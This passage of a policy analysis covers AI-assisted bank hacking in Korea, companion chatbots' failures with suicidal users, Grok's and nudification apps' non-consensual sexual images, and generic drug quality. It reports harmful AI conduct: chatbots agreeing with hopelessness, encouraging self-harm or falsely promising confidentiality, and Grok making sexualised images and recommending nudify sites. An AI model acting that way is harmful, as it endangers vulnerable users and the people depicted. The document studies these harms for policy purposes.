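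The models were also replaceable. If DeepSeek had blocked the attacker, ARTEX could have used GLM-5.3 or Grok instead, perhaps at a higher price and with more refusals. Neither stricter rules for Anthropic and xAI nor a rule for DeepSeek alone would therefore have done much to stop this campaign. To make much difference, a rule would have had to cover most of the available models, or the resellers and hosts.

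The breaches also appear to fall well short of New York's definition of a catastrophic risk, whichever companies made the tools.

### Whether the attacker needed AI

A skilled person could probably have carried out any one of these breaches without AI. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and entered less secure supporting networks. When regulators inspected 555 financial firms, they found deficiencies at 130, or 23%. Common failings included missing security updates, no round-the-clock monitoring and poor control of systems that manufacturers no longer supported. The FSC's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called this "deeply troubling" because regulators had repeatedly told firms to fix such problems, including after a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025.

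Woori and NH NongHyup also detected attempted break-ins but confirmed no leaks. This suggests defences made a difference, although Woori's chief executive attributed the bank's escape partly to luck.

AI seems mainly to have increased the speed and scale of the attacks. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), Lim said human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Earlier figures support this. Korean financial firms had reported 18 suspected attacks from overseas since the start of 2024, or about one every two months, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). In October, 16 firms reported breaches within two weeks.

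That comparison overstates the effect of AI if several unrelated attackers were involved, or if firms found old breaches once they started looking. A team of ordinary criminals could also have attacked many banks at once, and automatic scanning tools are much older than today's AI models. But a team has to recruit, pay and trust its members. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers thinks the case matters because AI let one person attack so many targets so quickly.

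The case is good evidence that below-frontier models can already contribute to real crime, which laboratory tests could only suggest. It is much weaker evidence about their share of the harm. Investigators knew which models were used only because the attacker left the files exposed, and more careful criminals may use different models. The attackers in 16 of the 18 earlier cases remain unidentified, so nobody can say how typical this case was.

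### The response from regulators and banks

The president ordered an investigation on 4 October. Police opened a formal case with 28 investigators, and by 9 October they had expanded the team to 43 and were working with other countries to block the attack servers (서, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*). Financial authorities warned consumers about scams and began a month-long effort to prevent fraud (Jun, 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*).

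The FSC's chairman admitted to parliament that the early response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The FSC now plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. According to *10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문* (오, 2026), the government also plans joint monitoring and tighter access controls because firms had been poor at detecting attacks and warning one another.

Banks responded mostly by planning larger security budgets. Shinhan plans to spend 115 billion won (about $86 million) on information security in 2027, nearly 2.8 times its 2026 budget. KB Kookmin is considering more than 100 billion won, up from 86.1 billion. However, budgets are a poor guide to spending. KB Kookmin expects to use only about 60% of this year's budget. At that rate, it would spend 60 billion won of a 100 billion won budget, well below its 2026 budget.

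The largest change is to network separation, a 2013 rule that requires financial firms to keep important internal networks apart from the outside world. Korea introduced it after a cyberattack disrupted banks and broadcasters. The rule makes it harder for banks to use outside AI services to find their own weaknesses, and in June regulators began granting temporary exemptions for this. On 5 November they announced that they would phase the rule out, with a detailed plan due by the end of March 2027 (Park 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). Experts warned that easing it before other protections are ready could create new weaknesses. The attacker failed to reach the core banking systems, which is a modest argument for moving slowly.

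Lim argues in *Fines won't fix problem* (Lee, 2026) that companies cannot handle such threats alone and that fines and stricter rules won't be enough. Lim wants the president's office to lead a task force.

These official measures all apply to financial firms or the police, and none regulates AI models. That is understandable, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and the author of ARTEX are in China. Better security at banks also stops attackers who use no AI, but it helps least at firms with little money to spend on it. The inspectors found deficiencies relatively often at electronic payment companies and online lenders, few of which could match Shinhan's budget.

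## Character.AI and the companion chatbots

The attacker in South Korea set out to commit crimes, but a companion chatbot can harm its users without anyone intending it. Companion chatbots keep up a relationship with the user, acting as a friend, partner, mentor or fictional character. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way, but their makers sell them mainly for answering questions and getting work done.

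### How Character.AI reached young users

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users invent characters, give them personalities and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). People came to talk to favourite characters from films, games and anime, so the company did not need the best model to attract them.

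By 2025 Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, according to its then chief executive, quoted in Yicai's *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (2026). The user count is less than half the 45 million that Mengesha and colleagues assumed, but the daily average comes to about 38 hours a month. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* reports that the app was popular with people aged 13 to 25.

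The company trained its own models at first. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehired both founders. Character.AI then largely stopped building models from scratch. Its explanation, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), was that "many more pre-trained models are now available". It later switched to fine-tuning open-weight models to save money.

### From the Setzer lawsuit to bankruptcy

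Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been struggling with his mental health and had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). She argued that the company had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children without adequate protection.

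The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death.

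Later that year Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that in January 2026 the company, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others. Because the cases settled, no jury ruled on what had caused the harm.

Kentucky has brought its own case. Its unredacted complaint, made public in October, alleges that in 2025 characters encouraged users, some of them apparently children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour after the company added safety measures, but a journalist's brief test could easily miss it.

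Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company also cited possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators as causes, but its filings described the business as unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

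The company then tried to sell its app along with private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, as Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). The proposed terms did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Jones reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) that consumer groups testing the app had earlier found a "therapist" character that promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

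Character.AI plans to sell its app and data for $32 million to a company formed in November, and to license other intellectual property to Disney for $20 million, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). On 2 December Character.AI said the sale would not include minors' data. A bankruptcy court in Delaware must approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 December.

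### Tests with simulated users in crisis

The most detailed comparison is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group Far.ai. It tested six products, using three different characters for Character.AI. An AI model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages: thinking about suicide and planning it. The model held 120 conversations of 20 turns with each product or character, 960 in total.

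A second AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, playing down the danger or discouraging contact with other people. It could flag more than one kind in the same reply.

| Product | Kind | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
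| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% |

Even the two best products gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations. When users began to plan, GPT-5.5 became safer, while Replika's average rose from 6 harmful marks per conversation to 18.

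GPT-5.4, which judged the conversations, may have been biased toward the related model GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but not its verdicts. The absolute percentages are therefore uncertain, but such bias is very unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and Character.AI.

An earlier test with human judges found a similar gap. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source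 of help in 73% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11%.

Smaller studies mostly agree. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews a test of 29 chatbot apps in which none responded adequately to a simulated crisis and 14 failed even a relaxed standard. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, two companion bots endorsed 58% of troubled teenagers' harmful proposals, compared with 25% for eight therapy bots, though two companions are too few to support a general conclusion. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) examined 1,674 conversations with Replika and found that it often mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm instead of redirecting it.

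The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and found that the leading general assistants were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were still too willing to help with related tasks, such as writing a farewell note, when they should have noticed the user's distress.

Companion apps may also help some people. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. But the survey couldn't include users who had died, so it is weak evidence about whether the apps do more good than harm.

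### Why a modest model can do serious harm

A chatbot needs little of a frontier model's capability to respond safely to an explicit mention of suicide. A simple filter could recognise many such messages, interrupt the character and show a crisis line number. A better model might help detect subtler signs of suicidal thinking.

But noticing the danger is not enough. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still did about as badly as the companion apps. An unkind character can't be the main cause, because Character.AI's "Best Friend" did nearly as badly as its "Bully Cheerleader". Liao and colleagues could not separate the effects of training, hidden instructions and product design. But Grok's result shows that a capable general model can also fail badly, and that a company's place at the frontier is an unreliable guide to how safe its products are.

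Several features of companion apps plausibly add to the danger. A character that always agrees and stays in its role is usually more pleasant to talk to, but in a crisis it may go along with a user's hopelessness. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-created characters, too many for staff to check by hand. The company also earned money from subscriptions and advertising, which gave it a reason to keep people talking.

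Long use creates more chances for something to go wrong. Chatbots' advice also tends to get worse during long conversations, according to a co-founder of the testing firm Mpathic in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic sells advice on this problem to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Lonely or very young users are probably also less likely to have someone nearby who would notice a conversation becoming dangerous.

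None of this requires a large training run, so a compute threshold is a poor way to identify a dangerous companion app. It works better for models that can break into computer networks.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. Liao and colleagues also mention a lawsuit involving Google's Gemini over a man's death.

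These cases support the argument about design. Many of them concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to correct in April 2025 because an update made it too flattering and agreeable. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a fictional 13-year-old asked about self-harm and received harmful content 44% of the time.

ChatGPT has so many users that even a low failure rate can harm many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people.

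Character.AI appears to have faced many more lawsuits per user than OpenAI. Its five settled cases amount to about one for every 4 million users, while the eight against OpenAI by November 2025 amount to about one for every 90 million. The comparison is rough, because publicity and lawyers' choices affect who sues and the Character.AI lawsuits started earlier.

The share-of-harm formula is simpler to apply here than in cybersecurity, because a failure in a crisis is about equally serious whoever made the chatbot. Each product's total harm depends mainly on how many crisis conversations it has and how often it fails in them. In the Singapore test, Character.AI's characters reached five harmful marks about five times as often as GPT-5.5. ChatGPT had about 35 times as many users as Character.AI in mid-2025, so Character.AI's users would need to have crisis conversations about seven times as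 often as ChatGPT's for the two products to cause equal harm.

That is possible, given the app's popularity with young people and how long users talked to it, but nobody has published the figures needed to check. Smaller companion apps probably each cause much less harm. The median companion in Brewster and colleagues' sample had 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for the median general assistant.

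If companion apps as a group fail five times as often, they cause half the harm once they handle a sixth of all crisis conversations. Comparing them with the average of all four general assistants in the Singapore test, including Grok, lowers the ratio to about 2.4, and they would then need to handle about 30% of the conversations to cause half the harm. On present evidence, companion apps are clearly more dangerous per crisis conversation, but the general assistants could well cause more harm in total.

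### Laws that cover small apps too

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companies of any size that offer Californians a chatbot able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise think it is a person. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

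Operators have extra duties towards users they know are minors. They must remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

SB 243 requires a protocol but does not set a minimum for how well it must work. Liao and colleagues write that no mandatory safety standards for companion chatbots exist, which is true only if a standard means a level of performance that a product must reach.

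The words "know to be minors" also create a loophole, because a company that never asks users' ages knows less about which ones are minors. In the 2025 sample, only five of the 15 companions had any age check, and Brewster and colleagues counted typing in a date of birth as one. The right to sue also does little to deter a company with no money. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that even a company once valued at $1 billion can run short of money.

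New York has had a similar law, enforced by the state's attorney general, since November 2025. Chatbot laws in more states take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek. The attorneys general have already used such laws in the bankruptcy case to argue that Character.AI can't transfer its platform without the safeguards the laws require. If the court agrees, the duties will pass to whoever buys the app.

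The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their products and protect children. The inquiry imposed no safety rules and did not cover the many smaller apps, although the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices at a company of any size.

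There is little evidence on whether small apps comply with the new laws. Brewster and colleagues collected their data before SB 243 took effect, and found that 7 of the 15 companions had a policy on self-harm, compared with all 10 general assistants. Liao and colleagues ran their test in mid-2026, when the California law was in force, and found a crisis referral rate of only 5.4% for companion apps, compared with 82.9% for general assistants. But the test covered only two companion companies, neither of them tiny, and used Singaporean personas, so it doesn't show that either company broke Californian law.

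Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send the state annual reports that include how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could give the first comparable figures for small and large products, if the smaller operators file them. Until then, nobody can say how many teenagers who lost access to Character.AI's open-ended chat moved to an app with fewer checks.

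## Apps that make fake nude images

Nudification websites, phone apps and messaging bots use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude or sexual image, usually without that person's consent. Most of the people in the images are women and girls. Many makers of these tools are much harder to find than Character.AI, which was a registered company that parents could sue and a bankruptcy court could supervise.

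### A market of hidden operators

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the largest recent survey of the market, found 181 websites in March 2026 that could make fake nude images. Together they drew about 40 million unique visitors a month, and one site drew 9 million. Of the 163 sites accessible in the UK, only two checked that users were adults.

There are fewer operators than sites. The researchers examined 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of sites, each of which seemed to have a single owner because its sites used the same icons. An owner with several sites can stay in business after losing one. The researchers also traced 14 companies, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none had transparent ownership in a single country. One of the busiest sites is registered in both England and Belize, and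 its terms of service specify Estonian law.

These apps typically build on open-weight image models, but Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that the apps' makers don't disclose which models they use. So nobody can trace a given image to a model developer or say how much of the market depends on open weights.

### Visits, revenue and victims

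KQED reported that San Francisco's city attorney counted about 200 million visits in the first half of 2024 to the 16 sites the city sued that August. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published a later count in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported another from a German think tank's analysis.

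| Period | Sites counted | Average visits per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | The 16 that San Francisco sued | 33 million | KQED |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | 10 million | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten busiest of 181 | 54 million | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| October 2026 | Ten leading sites | 38 million | NewsIreland.EU |

Each group chose its sites differently, so these figures don't show a trend. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, for example, included face-swapping and photo-editing sites that lacked safeguards, and many of their visitors may have wanted something harmless. Indicator's comparison with its own earlier count is more useful, and found that traffic to the ten sites it counted had grown 4% in six months.

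In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the industry may earn up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues cite a much larger figure from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. Together, the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those totals probably include downloads and spending by many people who used the apps as ordinary photo editors.

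Surveys suggest that many children have been victims. In a survey by the child-safety group Thorn, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. UNICEF estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been targets. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. UNICEF's estimate is 2,000 times as high. Some children may have counted crude edits or images they had only heard about, but that could hardly explain most of the gap, so public records of incidents must be missing nearly all of these cases.

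The share of targets who are not celebrities may also be growing. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the forum 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The earlier studies looked at specialist sites and collections of models, which may explain part of the difference.

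### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok posted the results as replies from its own X account. Requests surged on 31 December, when xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

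Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

- Conger and colleagues, at the *New York Times*, ran 525,000 images through two AI models. One looked for women and the other for sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, which comes to at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images covering about 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, this gives about 3 million.
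- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

The estimates differ largely because they count different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It was not a neutral party, since Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on X, but the *Times* reached an estimate of the same order of magnitude using a different method. All three estimates were based only on what the images showed, so they could not establish how many of the people were real or had consented.

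The figure for children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing about a week later. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. The restrictions seem to have worked on X itself, although the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 33,000 further requests in February and 15,000 in March.

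### Did Grok or the small sites do more harm?

Nobody has counted the images the small sites make, but their revenue allows a rough estimate. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found typical prices of 10 to 50 cents an image. At those prices, $36 million a year would buy between 72 million and 360 million images, or about 2 million to 9 million every nine days. The true number could be lower, because $36 million is the top of the revenue estimate and videos cost more. It could also be higher, because most sites give away a few free images.

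For nine days, Grok may have matched the output of the whole paid market. But even the low estimate of that market's yearly output, 72 million images, is 24 times the roughly 3 million sexualised images that Grok posted in those nine days, though nobody knows how many Grok made in private.

The images also caused different kinds of harm. Many of Grok's showed women in bikinis or underwear, while the apps mostly sell images of full nudity or sexual acts. But Grok published its images under a woman's own post, where she and her followers would see them, whereas an app's customer may keep an image private or send it to a whole school. The small operators together probably did more harm over the year than xAI, but xAI did far more than any one of them.

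The two sources of harm also reinforced each other. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research firm Graphika, found that when users on X asked Grok which nudification service was best, it recommended some and linked to them. Yet when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six chatbots for a list of such apps, all of them refused, including Grok, so a safeguard can evidently work in one part of a product and fail in another.

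xAI is a frontier company, but frontier safety law would have done little here. California's SB 53 came into force in the middle of the episode, and sexualised images of strangers fall far outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Companies that can reach a hidden operator

An anonymous operator still needs other companies to keep a site running and bring in customers. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and protects them from attack, served 58% of the 181 sites, and Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel together served about three quarters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no sign that these companies knew what the sites were doing. One provider's decision can be enough to close a site. The largest forum for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed for good in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, according to Ding and colleagues. But many nudification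 sites could probably move to another provider within days, so hosts would have to act together.

Payment companies have less control over these sites than the logos on them suggest. Stripe's name appeared on about 27 sites and PayPal's on 20, but the researchers couldn't confirm that either company handled the payments. Some sites routed what looked like ordinary card payments through a cryptocurrency firm, which makes it hard for card companies to see what customers are buying. Other sites accept the messaging app Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple or Google.

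Search engines brought in a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites, and simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to such sites on the first page. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies asking them to act. Removing the search links would mainly keep out new customers, because more than half of the visits came from people who went directly to the sites.

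Advertising bans also do little to reduce traffic to the largest sites, because display advertising brought in only 2.7% of visits to the top ten. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that the advertisers were typically smaller services, while the biggest relied on referrals and repeat customers. Bans are also hard to enforce. Patane describes advertisements that avoided words like "undress" and websites that showed a harmless page to automated checks. A network of about 45,000 apparently fake X accounts promoted a single service.

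App stores have more power, since removing an app stops new downloads from the store. Apple and Google deleted most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project reported in January 2026, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found others in March. By June the institute's searches found none, and Indicator reported that the two companies had removed another 43 apps it had flagged. In both cases, outsiders had found the removed apps. Stores can also influence large developers. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok.

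Sites that host AI models can also help. In 2025, the popular site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, which Medeiros and colleagues regard as proof that hosts can act effectively. But Ding and colleagues report that users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another host.

### What enforcement has achieved

City officials said San Francisco's lawsuit was the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). One company, Briver, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and paid $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the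 city had served papers on eight defendants and settled with two, and 11 sites had shut down, at least in California. But the growth that Indicator measured in late 2025 came after most of those closures, so customers seem to have gone elsewhere.

Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 for repeatedly advertising nudification apps on its platforms. Other advertisers continued to promote such apps there after the lawsuit. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification apps on Meta's platforms during 2025, including at least 9,156 after 10 September.

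The US Take It Down Act bans people from sharing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a report. This helps victims whose images appear on a public platform, but the act doesn't restrict the tools that make fake images. Most state laws don't either. Ding and colleagues found that only 5 of 63 explicitly cover technology companies. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law against offering nudification through a website or app.

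Since February 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request fake nude images of adults. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also makes it a crime to supply tools for making such images, though this offence may take effect later, as parts of British acts often do.

The broadest ban is the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act to prohibit systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, whatever the developer's size. But it covers images of adults only if they show intimate parts or sexual acts, so it would have allowed many of Grok's bikini pictures.

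The EU's ban on apps that make fake nude images took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU that afternoon, though one day is too short to judge whether the ban works. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but regulators have to locate a company before they can collect.

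### Standards and operators who ignore them

Safety standards work poorly against the operators of nudification sites. Hospitals and government departments can refuse to buy AI products that fail their safety conditions, but these sites don't sell to them. A law requiring every provider to pass a safety test would at least make the sites illegal, as the EU ban does. Their operators still wouldn't submit to the test, because customers pay for the very behaviour that would fail it.

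A pass mark could be much more effective against Grok and ordinary photo editors than against apps with hidden operators, because the makers of Grok and photo editors have other business to protect. To affect hidden operators, it would have to apply to the companies they depend on, for example by requiring hosts and app stores to drop any service on a regulator's list. Even then, it would not affect people who run a downloaded model at home.

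## Generic drugs: one standard, uneven factories

Operators who hide from regulators are an extreme case, but firms that follow the same rules also differ widely. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on how much factories produce from the same labour, equipment and materials. In the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. These industries are narrowly defined, and Syverson's example in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012) is saw-blade making. In China and India the average ratio is more than five to one.

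The gaps between plants also last. A plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next, so a fifth to a half would remain after three years.

Productivity is a poor guide to safety, however. A drug factory that stops checking its raw materials can make the same number of pills with fewer staff, which raises its measured productivity but makes the pills riskier. Most of these studies also measure output by revenue, so better quality counts only if customers pay more for it. Syverson reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive, but a safer plant gets no such advantage if its customers can't tell it is safer. Generic drugs are a good case for studying safety directly because many factories make the same product to the same standard.

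### The same drug from two countries

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine that other companies may make once its legal protection ends. Generics account for about 90% of American prescriptions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, approves a generic only if it is equivalent to the original. Foreign factories that supply the American market must meet the same legal requirements as domestic ones, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

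Approval covers a drug's design, but the quality of each batch also depends on how the factory makes it. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Ball (2025) gives the example of two firms with equivalent designs. One has well-trained staff, good equipment and premium ingredients, while the other has badly calibrated machines and suppliers that cut corners.

Ball, a professor at Indiana University, and four colleagues led by In Joon Noh tested whether this matters to patients. Their study, *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, appeared in *Production and Operations Management* in 2025. The FDA keeps the location of each drug's factory confidential, but Noh found a way to get it from a public database of drug labels.

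Of the 2,443 drugs in the sample, 1,284 came from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones, mostly the United States, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. India made 93% of the emerging-economy drugs. The researchers compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, the same form (such as a tablet) and the same route into the body.

They then counted reports in the FDA's database of adverse events, which are harms that patients suffer while taking a drug. They included only events that were both serious, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, and unexpected, meaning that the drug's label didn't list them. After adjusting for the amount sold and other factors, they found 54% more of these reports for the Indian drugs than for the matched American ones, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works.

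Older generics accounted for the whole difference. That fits Ball's explanation that prices fall as a drug ages and more companies compete to make it, leaving less money for quality. The 54% figure compares numbers of reports, so it doesn't measure a patient's chance of harm, which could be low for both groups.

### Objections to the study

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug makers, called the study "ill-researched", according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study linking Indian generics* (2025). The alliance objected that adverse-event reports can't prove that a drug caused the harm. The database of reports also contains duplicates and doesn't record how many people took each drug.

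The last of these objections is weak, since the researchers adjusted for sales. Duplicates would create a false difference only if they were more common for Indian drugs. Ball similarly points out that random errors make a real difference harder to find. The alliance also noted that companies report every event under a drug's approval number, whichever factory made the drug. The researchers could therefore have attributed some events to the wrong plant, but such errors would usually shrink the gap between countries.

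The objection about causation is stronger. Patients who get the cheapest version of an old drug might be poorer or sicker than those who get a more expensive one, and the adjustments may not have removed this difference. That difference could even explain why the gap appears only in older drugs, where price competition is fiercest. Dinesh Thakur, a public-health activist, replied in ThePrint that for many of the reported events, manufacturers themselves assess whether their drug was the cause, and that the FDA relies on the same data when it considers recalls. Thakur also said the study covered one of the worst periods for Indian drug makers, and that nobody knows whether they have improved since.

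The study is good evidence that equivalent generics don't always have the same results, but weaker evidence that the factories are the reason. It can't be used to judge an individual Indian manufacturer. John Gray, another co-author, said that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones.

### Why better factories earn no more

Doctors, pharmacists, insurers and patients can compare the prices of two generics but can't see which is better made. Ball argues that companies therefore compete almost entirely on cost. A factory can't charge more to cover extra testing, and it won't lose customers by testing less unless something goes visibly wrong.

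Buyers would probably use quality information if they had it. In a working paper, Ball and other colleagues report an experiment in which thousands of consumers and pharmacists chose between drugs. Participants strongly preferred American drugs to Indian or Chinese ones when the label showed only the country of manufacture. But when it also showed a quality rating, they preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. The choices were hypothetical, and a pharmacy or purchasing group often decides which version a patient gets.

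### Inspections with and without warning

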